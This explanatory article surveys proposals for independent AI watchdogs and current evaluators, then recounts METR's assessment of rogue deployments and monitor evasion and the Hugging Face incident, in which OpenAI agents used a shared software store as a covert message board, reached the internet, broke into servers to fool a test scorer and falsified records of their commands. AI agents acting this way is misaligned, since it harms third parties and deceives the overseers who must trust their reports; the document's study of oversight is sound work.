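# Independent watchdogs for advanced AI developers: what they do and what they need to work

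## What would an independent watchdog for AI developers do?

An independent watchdog for artificial intelligence (AI) is an organisation, outside both the developers and the government, that examines frontier developers and reports what it finds. Frontier developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Writers on AI safety have proposed such watchdogs since at least 2018, in forms ranging from a group of companies that police one another to an international agency backed by a treaty. A few non-profit organisations already do part of this work by testing frontier models, and since September 2026 some of their staff have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

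### Why anyone wants one

A developer knows far more about its models than anyone else does. Its staff have the model, the training records and the results of every internal test, including the ones that went badly. A customer, an insurer or a minister has the finished product and whatever the company chose to publish. Published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and a reader usually can't tell from it whether the company softened a bad result or left it out. (The paper has more than forty contributors. Several work for organisations that would do the auditing it recommends, which is worth bearing in mind.)

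The developer also has a financial interest in releasing a model, because the firm that decides whether it is safe enough to sell will earn the revenue. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. Competition adds to the problem because a careless company can make the same assurances as a careful one without paying for the same precautions. Buyers who can't inspect either company's practices have little reason to pay extra for the careful one.

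More openness would help, but some of the most important information, such as details of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, should stay private. So an independent watchdog has to read the private material and give everyone else a conclusion they can rely on, much as financial auditors do with company accounts.

A developer can fail to notice problems linked to its own work. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intruder in its systems, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own internal testing until days later, according to Fortune (2026). An outside examiner might have been useful even if everyone at OpenAI was candid, because they could not have disclosed a connection they hadn't noticed.

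### What the words mean

Third-party assessment is the broadest term and covers any examination of a model or company by an outside party. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a bank's network or whether it lies about having finished a task. An audit uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. Usage varies; Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to organisations as well as models, and use "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run.

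An evaluator might report that a model refused nearly every dangerous request in a test. An auditor would ask whether that was the same model the company released, who saw the result, and whether anyone could have stopped the launch if the result had been bad. An auditor can also ask about models the company uses only internally, which tests of public products don't cover.

### Four tasks, and what each one takes

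People first want a watchdog to examine AI developers. To do this, it needs access to the model, the records and the people who made the decisions, staff skilled enough to understand what they are looking at, and the freedom to choose its own tests. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. As a result, an examiner sees roughly what the company is willing to show.

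Endorsing means stating publicly that a practice, a claim or a model meets the watchdog's standard. It requires no legal power, but the standard must exist before the examination starts, and the watchdog must be financially independent enough to refuse an endorsement. At least some customers, insurers, suppliers or governments must also treat endorsed developers differently from others, because otherwise a developer loses nothing by going without an endorsement.

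To inform governments and the public, a watchdog needs the right to report its findings. Developers' contracts with outside evaluators can include a redaction right, which lets the developer remove material from a report before publication. The broader that right is, the more the developer can withhold. A watchdog may also need a confidential channel to officials for findings too dangerous to publish.

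A few proposals add a fourth task, stewardship, which means holding, controlling or running an AI system on behalf of others. This would require much more than the other tasks, since the body would need custody of the model, computers to run it on, security against theft by states, and a legal right to do all this. The body would also no longer be an outsider, and if it ran a powerful AI, it would need a watchdog of its own.

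Even without stewardship, a watchdog's tasks conflict. An examiner who depends on a company's permission has a reason not to tell the public about a serious failure, because doing so would probably upset the company. Much of the debate about watchdogs concerns how one body can both examine companies and inform the public.

### Who pays, who opens the door, who can compel

Several kinds of organisation superficially resemble watchdogs. Readers can tell them apart fairly well by asking who funds them, who gives them access and which of them can force a company to act.

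| Body | Who pays | Who grants entry | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | Donors, or a pool of money that no single developer controls | The developer, by agreement, unless a law says otherwise | Nobody; the watchdog can publish, or refuse an endorsement |
| Government regulator | Taxpayers, or companies through compulsory fees | The law | The regulator, through fines, orders or bans |
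| Commercial auditor | Usually the company under audit | The company, by contract | Nobody; the auditor can decline to sign |
| Industry self-regulator | Its member companies | Members, under rules they accepted on joining | The body, over its members; over others only with the state's help |
| Campaign group | Donors and supporters | Nobody; it works from public material and leaks | Nobody; it can embarrass, lobby or sue |

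Real bodies can fit more than one row of the table. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), often cited in the AI debate, is private and funded by the industry, but it polices Wall Street under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explains. The table is still useful for reading proposals, because many people who ask for a "watchdog" are describing one of the other rows.

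### Worley's self-regulator (2018)

An early proposal from inside the AI safety field was Worley's *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (October 2018). It suggested that those working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every task, should have a self-regulatory organisation like those of lawyers or engineers. Such organisations seldom start with legal power; they give members benefits and shun those who stay out. An AGI version could certify safety work, coordinate projects that would otherwise compete, and stay neutral between companies and nations.

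The case for it rests on an example. Two companies each spend $1 trillion to build AGI, and the market for it is worth $4 trillion. If one company builds AGI first, it takes the whole market and nets $3 trillion, while the other loses $1 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and each nets $1 trillion. Each company can either race or cooperate, where cooperating means aiming for a tie and using the time to work on safety. They tie if both race or both cooperate, but if only one races, it wins.

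Racing then pays a company $2 trillion more than cooperating, whatever its rival does. If the rival races, the company gains $1 trillion by racing but loses $1 trillion by cooperating. If the rival cooperates, the company gains $3 trillion by racing and $1 trillion by cooperating. Worley therefore estimates that penalties would have to exceed $2 trillion before a company preferred to cooperate. These figures leave out the damage from an unsafe AGI because it falls on everyone else. When Worley includes that damage, every outcome in which at least one company races becomes infinitely bad, and mutual cooperation is the only good outcome.

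Worley lists several ways a private body could change the companies' incentives: inspections to show each company that the other is cooperating, financial penalties written into contracts, public disapproval, shared discoveries, and the forced shutdown of any AGI that a company builds outside the arrangement. A trade association can't impose a $2 trillion fine, and Worley accepts that some of these measures need a state to enforce them. Worley also accepts that armed forces may be racing too. For both reasons, the organisation might have to work with an intergovernmental body such as the United Nations.

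Inspection deserves more credit than its place in that list suggests. Suppose each company can see at once when the other begins to race, and can respond by racing too. Then neither can race against a cooperator for long, so the $3 trillion prize is no longer available and both choices pay $1 trillion. A small penalty, or a mild preference for not causing a catastrophe, would then be enough to deter racing. On Worley's figures, a good examiner could therefore replace most of the enormous fine, subject to two big conditions, that it notices the racing in time and that the rival can still catch up.

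Worley also describes ways the plan could fail. The organisation might become a guild that keeps qualified researchers out, draw money and effort away from technical work, or create the impression that more is happening than really is. The last seems the most likely, since weak endorsements are easy to give and people like receiving them. Worley judged the idea worthwhile on balance if the body "were well managed", and that judgement depends heavily on the condition.

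### Karnofsky's IAIA (2022)

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked what a leading AI company and a neutral body should do if the company were close to building transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did). His hypothetical company, Magma, whose name he borrowed from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, expects to be able to build such AI within a year. It has between six months and two years to take precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. The neutral body is the IAIA, a hypothetical International AI Agency whose name echoes that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

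Karnofsky deliberately left the IAIA's legal form open. It could be anything from a private non-profit to an agency that states create by treaty. It would track projects that might produce transformative AI, act to censure or shut down dangerous ones, and do whatever else a central, neutral party can do better than a competitor.

The IAIA would monitor companies with their permission and help if it were a private non-profit, or with legal authority if it were a regulator. Until someone has an AI that is both very powerful and reliably safe, it would mostly monitor and advise. It would check that developers protect their models from theft, encourage good safety practices, and share information that helps everyone, such as evidence on whether misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) is a real danger and which methods prevent it. Companies have little commercial reason to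 produce such evidence, since their rivals benefit from it as much as they do. In the later stages of the scenario, the IAIA would also help deploy safe AI systems, which is a much larger role.

Karnofsky wanted the agency to share what it learned selectively, and more freely with cautious developers than with incautious ones, rather than publish all of it. Some information lowers risk whoever receives it. A description of a security hole, or of a training method that tends to produce deceptive models, lets even a careless developer fix something. Other information raises risk, above all the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because an incautious group that got hold of them could run a dangerous system without having to build it. The two kinds of information overlap, though. An explanation of how to keep a powerful AI under control will often contain hints on how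 to make one, and a demonstration that a model is dangerous usually also shows what it can do.

He did not say how the IAIA should decide who counts as cautious. This gap matters because whoever decides gives some companies useful technical knowledge and withholds it from their competitors. An excluded developer could fairly call the arrangement a cartel, particularly if the favoured companies had helped to set up the agency.

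In Karnofsky's account, the IAIA's main tool is informal legitimacy. He pictured an organisation that had attracted the best people in the field and argued its recommendations so well that governments would follow them by default, without a rulebook that tied specified events to specified responses. Where governments recognised it formally, a legislature could authorise action in advance so that officials could act quickly on its recommendations. In the most extreme case, if a dangerous deployment seemed imminent, the agency might recommend that governments suppress it by any means necessary, including cyberattack or the threat of military force. Magma could call for the same thing, but Karnofsky expected it to carry less weight, which makes sense because it would be asking governments to attack its competitors.

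An organisation normally earns that kind of standing through a long record of being right in public, but Karnofsky's scenario allows two years at most. An IAIA founded once the danger was obvious would probably lack authority. If informal legitimacy is to be the main tool, the organisation has to exist, and to have made some difficult calls correctly, well before anyone needs it.

He also mentioned that large providers of computing power could put stronger pressure on developers by giving preference to those the IAIA endorses. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and relatively few companies can supply them at that scale. If those suppliers served endorsed developers first, developers that turned inspectors away would have a harder time getting chips, even without a law requiring inspection. The United Nations (2025), in a brief on verifying frontier AI, gives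 reasons to think computing power suits this purpose: frontier training requires it, the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and operations on that scale are detectable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule for states, in which an international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI and countries without the certificate could not import advanced chips.

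A private arrangement in which suppliers of computing power send unendorsed developers to the back of the queue would be less reliable. The big suppliers include Google, which trains frontier models itself, and Microsoft and Amazon, which hold large stakes in companies that do. They would sometimes have to delay service to companies they have invested in. A rule about imports avoids that conflict of interest, but it relies on states to enforce it.

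Karnofsky explicitly assumed that Magma and the IAIA are both "good actors", working for a good long-run outcome for humanity, and that each believes this of the other. He called this set-up rosy and chose it to show how many strategies might be available. He thought that with less trust, Magma would stick to steps that didn't need the IAIA's cooperation, and the IAIA might start to treat Magma as an adversary.

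Monitoring by consent is the first thing to fail when a company has something to hide, because the company chooses what to show and can refuse access with no consequence except suspicion. Better examiners only partly fix this. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. Only AAL-4 would rule out serious deception by the company, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. For now, an examiner that needs the company's permission has to take some of what the company tells it on trust.

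If the IAIA acts in bad faith, selective sharing can become favouritism or a leak, and the agency can use preferential access to chips to punish developers its staff dislike. The arrangement can also fail when both sides mean well but neither can be sure of the other. For example, Magma's security team might withhold its most sensitive files because it can't check how the agency stores them, and the agency might notice the gap and become suspicious. This kind of failure seems the most likely and the easiest to fix, because secure procedures and a few years of uneventful cooperation would help build trust, though they wouldn't stop a company determined to deceive.

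### Safety companies that may not build AGI (2025)

*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, relies much less on goodwill. Private investment in AI in the United States alone came to $109.1 billion in 2024, while public and philanthropic spending on safety research was in the tens to low hundreds of millions, and much of the safety work happens inside the companies racing to build AGI. The proposal would address this by creating a set of companies, funded mainly by government, that would be barred from building AGI and would work only on guardrails.

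These companies would build sealed test environments, tripwires that shut a system down when it behaves dangerously, and tools for reading an AI's reasoning. They would attack models to find hidden faults, certify them before release and monitor them afterwards. A charter like a central bank's would protect them from day-to-day politics, and they would report to boards of scientists, ethicists and civil society representatives. They would have authority to audit AGI projects, order fixes and block unsafe deployments. Under the timetable, national companies would exist by 2026, an international network by 2028 and compulsory worldwide certification by 2030.

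This is a regulator in the form of a company, with public money, a legal right of entry and a power to block. Its distinctive feature is the ban on building AGI. That removes one conflict of interest, because a certifier with no model of its own gains nothing from being lenient to keep pace in a race. But the design creates another, because the same organisation would build the guardrails and certify the systems that use them. If a model escaped from one of its sealed environments, its certifiers would have to fault their colleagues' product. Other industries tend to separate the makers of safety equipment from the inspectors, and it's hard to see why AI should be an exception.

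*Independent AGI Safety Companies* does list other difficulties. Safety research and capability research overlap, so a strict ban on capability research would be hard to enforce. Developers recruit the best researchers. Rival nations may not trust one another's certifiers, and the scheme can't work without legal authority over those who ignore the certificate. In 2018, by contrast, Worley hoped that membership and disapproval might bring about much of the compliance needed.

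### The developers ask for oversight (June 2026)

In June 2026, the frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI made related but different requests within four days of each other. News coverage typically treated them as one request, as in Gizmodo's headline *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, and discussed the possibility of AI that designs its own successors. The essay said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development. It called for a way to coordinate this and for systems that would let developers verify that others had really stopped. It named no international body. It did ask who would adjudicate, what would trigger a pause and what would lift it,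 and it left those questions open. (Karnofsky was among the people who gave feedback on a draft.)

Four days later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) was more definite. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate leading AI efforts. They wrote that one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They gave a reason similar to Worley's, that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape".

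OpenAI had already taken this position in 2023, when Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an authority like the IAEA that would inspect systems, require audits and track computing power. According to Tech Newsday's *International agency urged to oversee safety of AI*, they stressed that companies would submit to inspection voluntarily and raised the possibility of limiting how fast capabilities grow.

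Anthropic's reasoning also resembles the 2018 example. A developer that carries on while others pause could take the lead, so a company that stops alone mostly changes who is in front. Anthropic expected that it would slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Inspection is valuable when developers are willing to cooperate on that condition, but the promise doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until somebody builds the means of verification. Anthropic acknowledged that this is hard, writing that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". This seems to conflict with the United Nations brief's view that large-scale computing is detectable. They can both be right if a satellite can find a data centre but can't show what is running inside it, in which case an inspector needs access to the machines or their records as well as the location.

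Critics doubted both the plan and the motive. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, one critic, Giansiracusa, saw "zero chance there will be a slowdown" and said Elon Musk would never agree to one. The same article noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days earlier, and that sceptics read such warnings as business strategy. The suspicion is reasonable, but hard to test from outside. How the companies respond when a specific body asks for specific access will be better evidence of their motives than their statements in June.

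More concrete designs followed quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems* (2026) reported that on 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party audits and a government power to stop dangerous deployments, modelled on aviation safety. A week later, AI executives discussed a possible international standards forum with heads of government at the G7 summit, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Altman then described that forum in the Financial Times. According to the summary in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the United States would lead the forum, which would set standards, give impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology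 available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman's forum would use access to the models as leverage, rather than access to chips as Karnofsky suggested.

The July proposal from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, comes closest to Worley's. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he described a standards body modelled on FINRA, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to enter the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Small companies and universities would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier. This exemption partly addresses the worry, reported in Axios' *Behind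 the Curtain* (2026), that complicated certification would entrench companies that already have the lawyers to handle it.

The plans differ most over the power to block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June and found that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment, whereas in Anthropic's the government can block or reverse one. Hassabis's plan would add this power later, if the voluntary stage goes well. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the companies' offer only if civil society helped write the standards and somebody could enforce them.

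None of the three company heads asked for a watchdog in the strict sense of an organisation independent of both the industry and the state. Amodei proposed a regulator, Hassabis an industry self-regulator with a federal supervisor, and Altman a forum in which governments sit. Independent organisations appear in these plans mainly as outside auditors who would carry out tests for somebody else. The companies' confidence in voluntary arrangements also did not last the summer. On 9 September, after some of its own agents had gone rogue, OpenAI asked for compulsory national requirements, saying that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

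## Who does this work now, and what have they found?

Several organisations already examine frontier developers. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a donor-funded American non-profit, does the widest range of work. It tests models before release, reviews companies' own risk assessments, and has begun to assess whole companies. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. All five have also given it access to their models and credit for using them. METR also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

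Three other groups are more specialised. Apollo Research, in London, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aim and hides this from the people in charge of it. Transluce builds software for searching the long records left by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands and using tools. SecureBio measures how far a model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, became embedded evaluators at OpenAI in November 2026.

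AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, mostly works out how audits should be done and argues for more of them. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, the source of the AAL grades. The AI Evaluator Forum is a coalition of these groups. A coalition is useful because a company that dislikes one evaluator's conditions can otherwise go to another.

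Scorecards don't require companies' permission, and companies can't redact them. AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman started in 2024, graded developers' safety practices using only public information. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is similar, but also uses companies' answers to a questionnaire. However, a company may get a low grade only because it publishes little, or a high one only because it writes good policies.

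| Body | Examine | Endorse | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes, both models and companies | No, though it comments on companies' own risk assessments | Yes, through public reports and work with governments |
| Apollo Research | Yes, models, mainly for scheming | No | Yes, through published research |
| Transluce | Yes, models and the records of agents | No | Yes, through published research and tools |
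| SecureBio | Yes, models, for biological risk | No | Yes, through published research |
| AVERI | Little; it mainly develops methods | No | Yes, about how audits should work |
| AI Evaluator Forum | No; its members do | No | Yes, about evaluators' shared positions |
| AI Lab Watch and similar scorecards | From public information only | Loosely, through grades | Yes, through published grades |

None of these bodies certifies a model or a company as safe enough, partly because they have no agreed standard and partly because a test that finds nothing wrong may be a poor test. METR comes closest to endorsing one when it says whether it agrees with a company's own assessment.

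In May 2024 Stein-Perlman complained that AI companies were barely using external evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude before their release in 2023, but it seemed to have had no special access since, and other evaluators seemed to have little. The complaint was fair then but is now out of date. In early 2026 four developers let METR test their most capable internal models, and that summer OpenAI brought outside investigators into its offices after a serious incident. But the companies still decide whom to invite and what to show them.

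### METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026)

On 19 May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on whether the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies could deliberately cause harm there. METR divided the problem into means, motive and opportunity, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement. The central scenario was a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

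Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in February and March, giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including each model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while it works). They also gave METR non-public information about how their staff use agents, how they monitor those agents, and what had gone wrong so far. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what METR did with the access and information.

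To study the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks (four of them its own) and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. The agents did best where they could easily check their progress. On one benchmark, they recreated, without seeing the source code, some complex programs that would take a person weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills an agent would need to deceive its own developer.

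METR relied mainly on real incidents to study agents' motives. It drew these from public documents, private reports by the companies, and cases of cheating in its own tests. METR rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which was sensible because critics often object that these lead the model towards the bad behaviour. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish or appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

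To assess opportunity, METR looked at how well the companies could catch a misbehaving agent. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of such an agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors weren't reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been. An AI agent wouldn't have this advantage, because it has to plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to beat the monitors.

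METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it, or kept it running once the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

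The reassuring part depends heavily on models having to think in readable text. METR had good grounds for assuming this in the spring, because the companies had given it details of their models' architecture, and none of the most capable models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. That may not stay true, so a conclusion about models from February could be wrong about models from September. In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had described its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and asked how technical changes to the model would affect oversight.

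METR draws the related lesson that outsiders should assess a company at regular intervals rather than assess each model when it goes on sale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out a plan for such assessments and lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

METR gave each company a private report before publication, and the companies could approve which of their non-public evidence it made public. Readers therefore got METR's conclusions with only part of the evidence behind them. A second exercise suggests that at least some of the developers were willing to go through it again, which is clearer evidence of how they took the conclusions than anything they said. METR calls the published report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development so far. It made this claim to its supporters, but it is hard to name a more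 rigorous assessment.

### The Hugging Face incident (July 2026)

Seven weeks after METR published its report, agents at OpenAI began the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May. OpenAI was training and testing agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and in most cases intended the agents to have no contact with each other or the internet. But the sandboxes had access to Artifactory, a shared store from which agents could install software. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then began using the store as a message board, and by 26 May one of them had used the store to reach the internet.

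An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory out of service, and the people who handled the outage did not know how much the earlier discovery mattered. OpenAI's security team rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the message board, and the company resumed its tests.

The test at the centre of the incident was ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. In each one, an agent must use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some of the problems may be impossible. There were 198 problems, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also turned off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products, to see what the models could do.

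Agents stuck on these problems rebuilt the board by 8 July. They got back onto the internet, found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online, and used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on dozens of the company's servers. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and on 21 July the company announced that it was responsible.

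This was arguably not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, since OpenAI had started the agents itself. But it fits METR's findings from the spring uncomfortably well. The agents went far outside their instructions to appear to finish a task. They went unnoticed for more than a week, but the company stopped them soon after it started looking.

### The outside investigation

METR responded to the news by calling on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. It wanted independent researchers to carry out those investigations, or at least review them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July, METR agreed with OpenAI to carry out one such investigation.

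Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they agreed to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question, and the others resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations.

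OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. After they wrote up their findings and their doubts about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents did and thought), which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A report based on these alone would have depended on OpenAI's judgment of which agents mattered. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule, which was meant to catch every agent that had used the main message board.

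To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators also picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had the agents that had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many of the transcripts had small gaps. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the investigators' questions. The investigators could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had barred even its own researchers from accessing.

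The investigators could not read all of the more than 70,000 messages and files themselves, and a single transcript could be as long as a shelf of books. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR reports that these AI readers made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and that they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI reader failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that its AI readers had lied. A model from another company would have been a less compromised reader, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system see its data.

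The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The usual explanation, from early accounts, was that they broke in to steal the answers to the test, but they could already produce the answers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they had worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags. They had also concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating.

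OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and passed.

OpenAI's own account puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes the worry about the scorer. The difference affects what a developer should fix. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them, whereas giving agents an acceptable way to report that a problem is impossible might have. (OpenAI says it is now training its models to do this.)

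The agents were surprisingly well organised. One, which called itself PHASEONE[big] in the published version, handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered to end their attempts early, probably failing their task, so that the group could see how the scorer reacted. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent some hours on the board when the attack began joined in, and their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left.

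The investigators also found agents falsifying the records of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All were small, obvious trials. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' motives, but it offers no reassurance about the method, because anyone investigating a later incident would be relying on the same kind of record.

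METR published its 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released a 37-page report of its own. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the work. It used this right to limit direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, where METR's private report had over a hundred, and to remove some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where METR said otherwise.

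METR wrote in a footnote to its report that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this had influenced some of its judgement calls. It stood by its substantive claims. Few auditors would admit such an influence in print, and METR deserves credit for doing so. But readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had had a legal right of access.

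### What the investigators could not examine

The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. OpenAI told METR that it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and the end date because the final significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. Both dates make sense for an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out the message boards that agents had been using since May and the period from 13 to 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

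The scope of METR's investigation excluded some subjects whatever the date: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, whether OpenAI had investigated it properly, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR did not check OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication. OpenAI says it hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the report's main findings.

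Members of Congress soon objected. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar partly by referring him to METR's report. Casar (2026) replied on 2 September that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. He asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether the company had told any government agency about the incident. He also pointed out that neither report included the instructions the agents had received.

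In a letter a week later, Blumenthal went further. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation, allowed data from only a single week, and limited other access. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested. Nearly all the data did come from a single week, although the agreed period was longer. METR described OpenAI's conduct more warmly, calling the company very forthcoming and saying that it had shared additional data on request. Both descriptions can be true, since OpenAI seems to have been generous with evidence on the seven agreed questions, but METR had no right to ask others.

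Blumenthal also raised a finding that the investigators had no chance to make. Other researchers had discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI agents that had used it for weeks to communicate with one another. Those researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the posts by June. They found the posts without any access to OpenAI, which is a good argument for having some watchdogs that work entirely from outside.

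The letter also shows how findings can change when others repeat them. Blumenthal described agents planning to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort, while METR had described agents that gave up their own attempts to gather information about the scorer. Blumenthal's version suggests agents evading human pursuers, which is more frightening than what METR reported. A watchdog that wants to inform governments may need to explain its reports as well as write them.

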